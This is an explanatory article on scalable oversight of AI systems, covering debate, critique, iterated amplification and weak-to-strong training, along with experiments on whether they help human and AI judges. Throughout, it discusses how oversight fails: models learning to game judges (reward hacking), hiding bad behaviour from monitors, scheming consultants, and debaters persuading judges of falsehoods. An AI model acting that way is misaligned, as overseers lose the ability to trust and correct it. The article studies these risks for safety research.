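# Downsides and failure modes of scalable oversight for AI systems

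## What is scalable oversight, and what must hold for it to work?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a weaker judge accurately supervise a more capable AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. The judge, or overseer, may be a person or a smaller, more trusted model. In one method, two AI systems argue in front of the judge. In others, an AI system points out flaws in a piece of work, or the judge splits it into parts small enough to check. Researchers developed these methods because AI training usually depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, and on hard tasks this is often too difficult or too expensive for them.

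Modern chat assistants get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the predicted ratings then serve as the reward in further training, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can judge the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater can reliably tell whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label an image, but neither can score economic policy, because no single person can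 take in enough of the situation to judge the decisions, and their effects on the economy take years to appear.

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where it meant combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones, because people don't have time to evaluate every training example carefully. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Since they can't do that for every training example, they fall back on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under a rug.

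Later definitions emphasize the judge's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time would not be enough, since the judge might miss an error however long they looked. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, keeps both this emphasis and the earlier one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's version, "amplified oversight", which has the most demanding goal. The verdict should be as good as one from a human who understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and could reflect on them without limit. This is an ideal to aim at, and nobody could test directly whether it had been met.

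### The main schemes

Suppose an AI system has written a hundred-page report concluding that quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds with newly created money, helped the economy. The judge is an intelligent official with one afternoon to review the report and no training in statistics. An estimate on page 61 counts the same country twice, and the report's conclusion depends on that error.

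In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest between two AI systems. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the example, one debater defends the report and the other says that page 61 counts a country twice. If the defender denies it, the challenger quotes the two rows, and the official only has to compare them. The official would find it harder to settle the further dispute over whether the error overturns the conclusion.

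A debate can be short because it follows only one of the many lines of argument the two sides could have pursued. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes lie below a huge number x. She must also state how many lie below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, names that half. She splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If x has n binary digits, this takes about n steps, while checking every number below x would take up to 2ⁿ.

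In the terms of complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished solution x to a question q, using a quick test H, can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". Debate extends this to questions of the form "there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H comes out in the first speaker's favour". With perfect play and a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. Human judges are not algorithms, and real debaters do not play perfectly. Their original game also lets both debaters choose their answers, and even agree, whereas most experiments assign them opposing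 sides, so one has to defend a falsehood.

Critique is a simpler form of help, in which no second AI has to argue back. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) studies a scheme in which a critic reads the work and writes down what is wrong with it. The official reads the criticisms, checks the serious ones and then scores the report. The critic helps only if it can explain the flaw in words the official can follow, and a model might well correctly rate the report as poor without being able to point to the flaw on page 61.

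Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, breaks a question into smaller ones. The official cannot say whether the report supports its conclusion, but can ask whether each table uses the right data and whether the cited studies contain what the report attributes to them. Copies of an AI model answer these smaller questions, and the official combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce alone what the official and the copies produced together. If H is the human and X the model, the team of H and several copies of X is written Amplify^H(X), and training moves X towards it. The improved X makes the team better, and the cycle repeats. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. The 2018 experiments were small. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of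 the human. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. People first train a model, A₁, on a narrow task that they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge A₂, which does something harder, and A₂ helps them judge A₃. In one of the paper's examples, an AI runs experiments and writes them up, while a helper checks that it ran them correctly and that the text is clear, novel and true to the results. Between them, the helpers must check every part of the work. If none of them checks the choice of countries in the report on quantitative easing, training puts no limit on what the model does there. The paper also leaves open whether mistakes in A₁ cause larger ones in A₂ or die out. If someone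 could bound the error at every step, the case for trusting the last model would resemble a proof by induction.

Burns and colleagues took a different route, which leaves the judge as weak as before. Say the official grades thousands of reports and gets many of the grades wrong, and a much stronger model trains on them. It could simply copy the mistakes. The hope is that the strong model has already picked up, from its earlier training, what a sound report looks like, so that even flawed grades are enough to bring this out. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

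PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on the task. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, simple training typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, which are missing on the tasks that matter most. Burns and colleagues contrast their method with scalable oversight because the method doesn't improve the supervision, but Overman and Bayati (2026) count it as part of the field in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

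### What experiments compare

A protocol is the fixed set of rules for one of these methods, covering who speaks, what the judge sees and how the verdict is reached. To test whether a protocol helps, researchers need a baseline, the simplest being the judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, called consultancy, in which a single expert, human or AI, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign that answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one rater faces one model and nobody else points out its errors. A model under RLHF may drift into arguing persuasively for falsehoods, whereas the experimenters instruct the consultant to do so.

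When consultants are randomly assigned an answer to defend, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself. A judge who always believes the consultant then does exactly as well as the consultant, which would have meant 84% on the text questions where both had the same information. Kenton and colleagues suspect that assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, and suggest that what matters most for training is whether the weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, which average accuracy can hide.

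Experimenters also have to create the gap between judge and AI artificially. Often they hide a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, which replaces "thinks better" with "knows more", as Irving and colleagues put it. This is convenient but imperfect, because an official who has not seen page 61 is in a different position from one who has read it and cannot understand it.

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, comes closer to the real problem. It needs a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The non-experts use a protocol to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result. In the running example, officials would try to get a sound report from the model, and economists would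 see it only at the end. If the report fails, the researchers revise the protocol and repeat the process until they have a protocol that non-experts can use successfully on the first attempt. It has to work the first time because no expert could score the work of a system that is better than all of them. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and their answers to multiple-choice questions were checked against known answers instead of being scored by experts.

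### Training and deployment

A model that has not been retrained has had no chance to adapt to its judge, which is one reason to distinguish between two uses of oversight.

In training, the judge's verdicts become the reward signal. One wrong verdict among thousands does little harm, but a pattern of wrong verdicts teaches the model a habit. If the judge tends to trust reports with many tables, the model will learn to produce them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats scalable oversight entirely as a problem of accurate training supervision, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains the interest: a weaker system that can judge a stronger one accurately could also supply the feedback to improve it. Irving and colleagues suggest that people judge only some debates and that a model trained to predict their verdicts judges the rest. Debate's theoretical guarantees apply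 only to debaters that have finished training against the judge. Kenton and colleagues, like the work they built on, instead prompted existing models to play the roles, and they describe their results as a proxy for what training would do.

In deployment, the verdict decides what happens to one output, such as whether the ministry publishes the report or whether an AI agent may run a command. A single missed error can do the damage, and a false alarm, where the reviewer reports an error that isn't there, blocks good work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person reviewing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. They analyse reviews made up of many small checks. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the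 model may answer poorly or a tired reviewer may make a mistake. If each check on a true claim goes right with probability 0.95, the claim is guaranteed only about a 0.6 chance of passing ten checks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Overman and Bayati manage a similar trade-off for agents that take many actions in a row. Several weak overseers score each proposed action against a safe default, such as doing nothing, and the agent pays a penalty for departing from it. The weight of the penalty, λ, must be large enough to prevent unsafe actions but small enough that the agent still acts. It changes after every step by the rule λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α), where ℓₜ is the observed harm, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The rule depends on someone observing the harm afterwards, which is much harder for a subtle error in a report than for a program crash.

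Shah and colleagues advise caution about also using a monitor as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. For deployment, they suggest that a monitor that needs few resources check everything and pass suspicious cases to monitors that need more, such as a debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

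### The conditions

Scalable oversight requires that evaluating work be easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks, though not all. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed trip is quick. But checking a bare yes-or-no answer may require solving the problem again. Asking for an explanation helps, because following an explanation is usually easier than devising one. For critique, Saunders and colleagues need a narrower assumption, that the evaluator finds it easier to check a criticism than to evaluate the whole answer.

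Debate needs truth to have an advantage in argument. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone. The claim assumes that the debaters are roughly equal in strength and that the honest one can find the flaw in a false argument. The second assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

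The judge will make mistakes, but the schemes can tolerate them if they are not systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but a consistent bias does not, and training pushes the model towards whatever that bias favours. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Shah and colleagues raise a related doubt about every scheme that reduces hard questions to simple ones, since people may be systematically biased on the simple ones too.

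Helpers must not share errors with one another or with the model they check. A critic that overlooks the double-counted countries on page 61 for the same reason as the report's author doesn't help catch the error. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the need for evenly matched debaters, because the easiest way to match two debaters, which Irving and colleagues suggest, is to run the same model twice.

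Finally, checking must not take too much money, computing power or time from the judge. Leike and colleagues say aligned systems should cost no more and perform no worse than others, because developers would otherwise have a reason to skip the oversight. Any of these conditions may stop holding after it has been met. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap (the difference in ability between the overseen model and its overseer) widens.

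Oversight can fail in three broad ways. It can be unreliable, meaning that the judge reaches wrong verdicts or is too confident in its verdicts, even when no one is exploiting the process. It can be gameable, so that a model in training learns to produce what the judge rewards instead of good work, which is a form of reward hacking. Or it can be too slow or expensive, so that the verdict arrives after the action or the operator checks only a fraction of the output. One failure can lead to another. An operator who can't afford a debate over every report will rely on some simpler sign of quality, which a model can game as the cleaning robot did when it swept the mess under the rug.

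## Do human judges become more accurate, or only more confident?

Help from an AI system can make a judge more accurate, more confident, or both. A judge is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated judge who is often unsure is still useful because the operator can send the doubtful cases to someone else, but when a judge is confident and wrong, the operator has no sign that the case needs a second look.

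### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias*, published by the AAAI conference in March 2026, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions outside their expertise. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, adjusted their estimates, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools, and adjusted their estimates again. All participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by the same model, to look into when checking its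 answer.

The guidance did not improve accuracy. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Both groups did slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model without doing any research. On average, participants rejected at least one of the model's correct answers for every error they caught.

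People became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident still after the web research, even on questions where the model was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so the research gave them some useful information, but not enough to turn them against the wrong answers. A second wave of 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

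Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. One participant, who had moved towards a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

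The guidance gave people a poor chance of finding such information. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions that the model had got wrong, and judged that on average only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In one Lojban item, people had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single verb. The guidance included a suggestion to look up both verbs, which was directly relevant to the choice. It also included a suggestion to look into Lojban idioms, which could use up the 20 minutes and turn up nothing relevant. Someone who follows several unhelpful leads like this and finds nothing to contradict the answer may feel that they have checked it thoroughly.

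Finding nothing against an answer is only weak evidence for it if the search would probably have missed an error. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a third of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. It would expose four of the model's 12 errors, leaving eight alongside the 36 right answers. A person who found no contradiction should then be about 82% confident in the model's answer (36/44), up from 75%. That rise would be reasonable, and it would also happen on the eight undetected errors. So rising confidence in wrong answers does not by itself prove bias, and the experiment does not show how much of the rise was unreasonable.

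The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to work without seeing the model's answer. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, they separately recruited ten people to work that way. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing an AI answer first pulls the scores of both strong and weak participants towards the model's own.

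In a preliminary study, the same team had let people question the model directly instead of searching the web. The 192 participants answered four questions each, in the same subjects, after chatting with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

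When the model's own answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight, people who had read the arguments for both sides were right more often than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating, and the apparent benefit disappeared in the main experiment, where the guidance replaced the opposing arguments. The transcripts include 192 cases in which the model was initially wrong, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent with one another.

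It isn't unusual for a person and an AI system to do worse together than the system would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When the AI was better than people at the task, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

### Deference that looks like oversight

By contrast, an influential early experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people were more accurate with a language model's help. Participants answered four-option questions while chatting with a model much weaker than today's. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people using the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, which asks about short stories that participants had only five minutes to look through, the corresponding figures were 49%, 67%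 and 77%.

These averages exclude one participant on each task who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The design requires people who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, with confidence going from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, they had underrated themselves by about 11 points, but after the increase their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Even on the MMLU questions where the participants' combined vote carried 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

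Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out what had produced the gain. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The message counts don't prove this, because people would also send more messages about questions they found harder. But this strategy could account for most or even all of the gain.

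Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions might know 43 answers in 100 and guess at the other 57, getting about 14 of them right by luck. Suppose this person keeps the 43 known answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest. The model was right 57% of the time when asked directly, without special prompting, so it would add about 32.5 correct answers, for a total of 75.5%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, and that the model is as reliable on questions people can't answer as on those they can. Still, it shows that people could have scored this well without evaluating any of the model's arguments.

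Suppose the AI system's report on quantitative easing, from the earlier example, makes 100 factual claims, ten of them false. The official reviewing it already knows the facts behind 40 of the claims, including four of the false ones, and accepts the other 60 on trust. After the official corrects those four, 94 claims are right, up from 90. The official caught none of the six errors outside their own knowledge, including the double-counted country on page 61, but a researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the review works.

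Suppose a better model writes the next report and makes no mistakes about anything the official knows. If it still makes six mistakes elsewhere, the official corrects nothing, and the two together score 94, the same as the model alone. The official behaved the same way both times, so the apparent benefit the first time came from knowledge that the first model lacked. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more.

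Deference doesn't explain the QuALITY result. The message counts there show no such pattern, and participants could not have known the answers in advance because the stories were unfamiliar. Many asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text, or searched the story for a name the model had mentioned. They could check the model's claims this way because they had the story in front of them. Participants in the later experiment had no such convenient source for the lawyers' and surgeons' questions.

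### When debate helps people

Early tests with people were discouraging for the idea that an opponent in a debate keeps the judge from deferring too much. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used human writers instead of AI debaters. One set of writers argued for each of two answers to a question about a story, and another set wrote rebuttals. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72% of the time, wrong 21% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Judges who saw no arguments were right 75% of the time and wrong about 17% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was a slight tendency for arguments to make judges confidently wrong. That tendency disappeared when the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

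Two later studies found clear benefits. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, argue about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert defended a randomly assigned answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy and 60% without help. The models used in both studies are now outdated, but the studies remain the clearest evidence that debate can help a person who lacks the relevant information.

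That information explains much of the difference from the 2022 result. Parrish's judges could look at the story for up to five minutes, and even those who saw no arguments received relevant quotations, so debate could add little. Michael's and Khan's judges depended on the debaters for every quotation, and software confirmed that each one came from the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a version of the story that supported it. Many disputes, such as those over economic policy, have no text that settles them.

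Judges' mistakes also show what an opponent contributes. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side had not used the evidence well, which happened in 46% of wrong verdicts. A more skilful debater could fix that problem, whereas a more skilful consultant would make it even harder for the judge to get the evidence. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

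Debate did not make judges more accurate than consultancy when the debaters were poor. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending falsehoods at the time, and judges were right more often when the consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

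The stories in these studies were fictional, so the judges had no prior opinions about them, but people judging an AI system's work on public health or economic policy often have opinions on the subject already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one assigned consultant, and all the AI systems could cite reference sources.

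Across both groups, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged at 60.0%, 10 points below debate. For judges with mainstream beliefs, debate's advantage was 15.2 points, partly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. These judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, the advantage was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised their accuracy by seven points, as much as it did for the other group, but consultancy raised it too.

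The largest recent study found that debate made human judges more accurate even when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human verdicts on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after reading a debate (p = 0.028), while another group showed no real change after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

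The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All four groups chose between two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further.

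### How far to trust a confident judge

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often, which they generally are after a debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, verdicts in the main debate and discussion groups were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A quarter of those confident verdicts were still wrong, and an operator who relied only on them would discard more than 70% of all verdicts.

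Khan and colleagues had a better result. Their judges tended to be underconfident after debates. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Michael's judges, working on the same kind of question, were underconfident at lower confidence levels but overconfident when they said they were more than 90% sure.

On contested claims, people overrated themselves more. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0:

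Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. After consultancy, people scored 0.335, so their stated confidence was more misleading than if they had always said 50%. After debate they scored 0.231, slightly better than always saying 50%. People with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session became 20 points more confident on average in a consultancy, and still became 10 points more confident in a debate.

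### Which comparison is fair?

Most of the favourable results for debate come from comparisons with assigned consultancy. Recchia's participants faced open consultancy, with a model that chose its own answers and was right three times out of four. The choice matters a great deal, because a judge's accuracy in a consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right. If that share is c, then

accuracy = c × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − c) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

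In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. At those rates, judges would be right about 60% of the time with a consultant that is right half of the time, ten points below debate. With a consultant that is right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly above debate's 70%. Debate's advantage disappears once the consultant is right in about 70% of cases. This rough estimate assumes that judges would treat an answer the consultant chose freely like one it was assigned. If they knew that the consultant was usually right, they would probably believe it more often, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

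Simply copying an AI's answers is an even harder baseline to beat. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge that could read the stories scored 92.5% and the human judges scored 88%, so a person who copied the AI would probably have done better. The gap is much larger in Carro and colleagues' study, where five commercial models weaker than the debaters got 85% to 93% of the claims right before reading any debate, while people got 57.6% right after one.

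Assigned consultancy is still useful because it measures how well a judge resists a determined liar. A model that knows the answer can score 92.5% while it is honest, but the judge needs protection in case it isn't, and a test in which the expert never lies on purpose reveals little about that protection. Open consultancy measures whether a protocol adds anything to the help people would get from an ordinary model.

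Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that even a scheming model could be allowed to choose its side if training rewards it for giving the most convincing answer and justification it can. If true answers are easier to defend, such a model has a reason to choose them. Khan, who led the 2024 debate study, objected that lay judges would struggle to tell truth from lies without an opposing side. A capable model could give them a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and they might accept whichever one they heard. In a debate they would hear both and could believe only one. Roger and Khan disagree about whether a truth is more convincing than a lie when judges hear only one side, and the answer may well differ between subjects. Recchia's open consultant was not trained in the way Roger proposed. Adding that training would make the protocol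 harder to outperform if Roger is right, but more dangerous if Khan is right.

The different baselines explain much, but not all, of the apparent conflict between the studies. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, debate also improved people's accuracy relative to their own starting point, which the choice of consultant can't explain. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit even though they didn't use consultancy at all. Recchia's team tested one-turn arguments and research guidance, which are weaker forms of help than a debate with several rounds, so their results don't show that a full debate would fail against open consultancy. When they published, they knew of no public experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues again compared debate with assigned consultancy, so their study doesn't provide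 such a result.

Real judges may also know the model's own answer before a debate begins. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". An official who has read the report on quantitative easing knows the model's answer is that the policy worked, and one who hasn't could often guess. Debate experiments usually hide the model's answer by assigning the sides, so they measure how well people judge two arguments that start on equal terms. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing judges the model's answer first, to test whether debate still helps.

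Such an experiment would need many more questions than existing experiments have used. An open consultant that is right 95% of the time makes two or three mistakes in 48 questions, too few to show whether judges notice them. This is a practical reason to assign the sides. Researchers could instead pick questions that the model often gets wrong, and report judges' accuracy separately for its right and wrong answers. Anyone could then put both figures into the formula above to calculate how the protocol would perform with a more or less reliable model.

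## When do AI debaters and critics fail to help an AI judge?

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that AI training produces, so AI models would have to do most of the judging. Models are also convenient for experiments. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, about 150 times as many as they collected from people.

A debater can help an AI judge that can't see the evidence by quoting it. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, AI judges that could not read a story answered questions about it correctly 76% of the time after a debate and 54% of the time without one, according to Quanta Magazine. Consultants, who were assigned an answer to defend, had a worse effect. *Confirmation bias* notes in its review of this work that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who defended the wrong answer half of the time, so accuracy fell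 as the consultants improved.

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from passing on evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. Passing on evidence is risky if the judge can't confirm it. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which studies debates about images before a judge that can't see them, warns that an eloquent model may describe things that aren't in the picture and so mislead the judge.

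### When both debaters are wrong

Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported largely negative results in February 2026 from tests in which the judge could see the proposed answers. They let debaters choose what to defend, so both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could rule that they were. In one pairing GPT-5-mini argued and the smaller GPT-5-nano judged, and in the other Qwen3-8B argued and Qwen3-4B judged. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. Across 16 combinations of task, models and format, judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11, about equally well in four, and better in one.

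In nearly every case, judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers as when they also saw arguments. When two GPT-5 debaters each proposed a program, the judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs after seeing the programs alone, 39% after two consultants had defended them separately, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

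Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Suppose two AI systems write reports on quantitative easing, and both count the same country twice. If they spend the debate arguing about which statistical method is better, the judge may pick the better method and never ask whether the data are sound. Debate can expose a flaw like this only if at least one participant knows about it and has a reason to mention it.

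Debate beat consultancy in only one combination, but that result gives some grounds for optimism. On ARC-AGI, with one GPT-5 proposer and one critic, the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised judges' accuracy with debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Better arguments may therefore help debate more than consultancy, although on the programming problems the same selection gave consultancy a small advantage.

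The debates also exposed mistakes in the tests used to grade the programs. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original programming tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. These flaws can cause an experiment to count a judge's correct verdict as an error. Repairing the dataset raised judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than most protocols do.

### What the critic has to add

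In May 2026 the same group published more favourable results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One AI system, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, the same model in a different role, examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

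The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. A program can check the answers to both. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so the critic could help only by making the solution easier to evaluate.

The researchers did not use plain accuracy as their main score, because a judge can get a fairly high accuracy by agreeing with everything. Suppose that 608 of 1,000 proposed answers are correct. A judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate but has not caught a single error. Macro-F1 penalises this. It first gives the judge a separate score for each of the two classes, correct answers and incorrect ones:

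F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

For a given class, TP is the number of answers the judge correctly puts in it, FP is the number it wrongly puts in it, and FN is the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The judge that always agrees has an F1 of 1,216/1,608, or about 0.756, for the correct answers and 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

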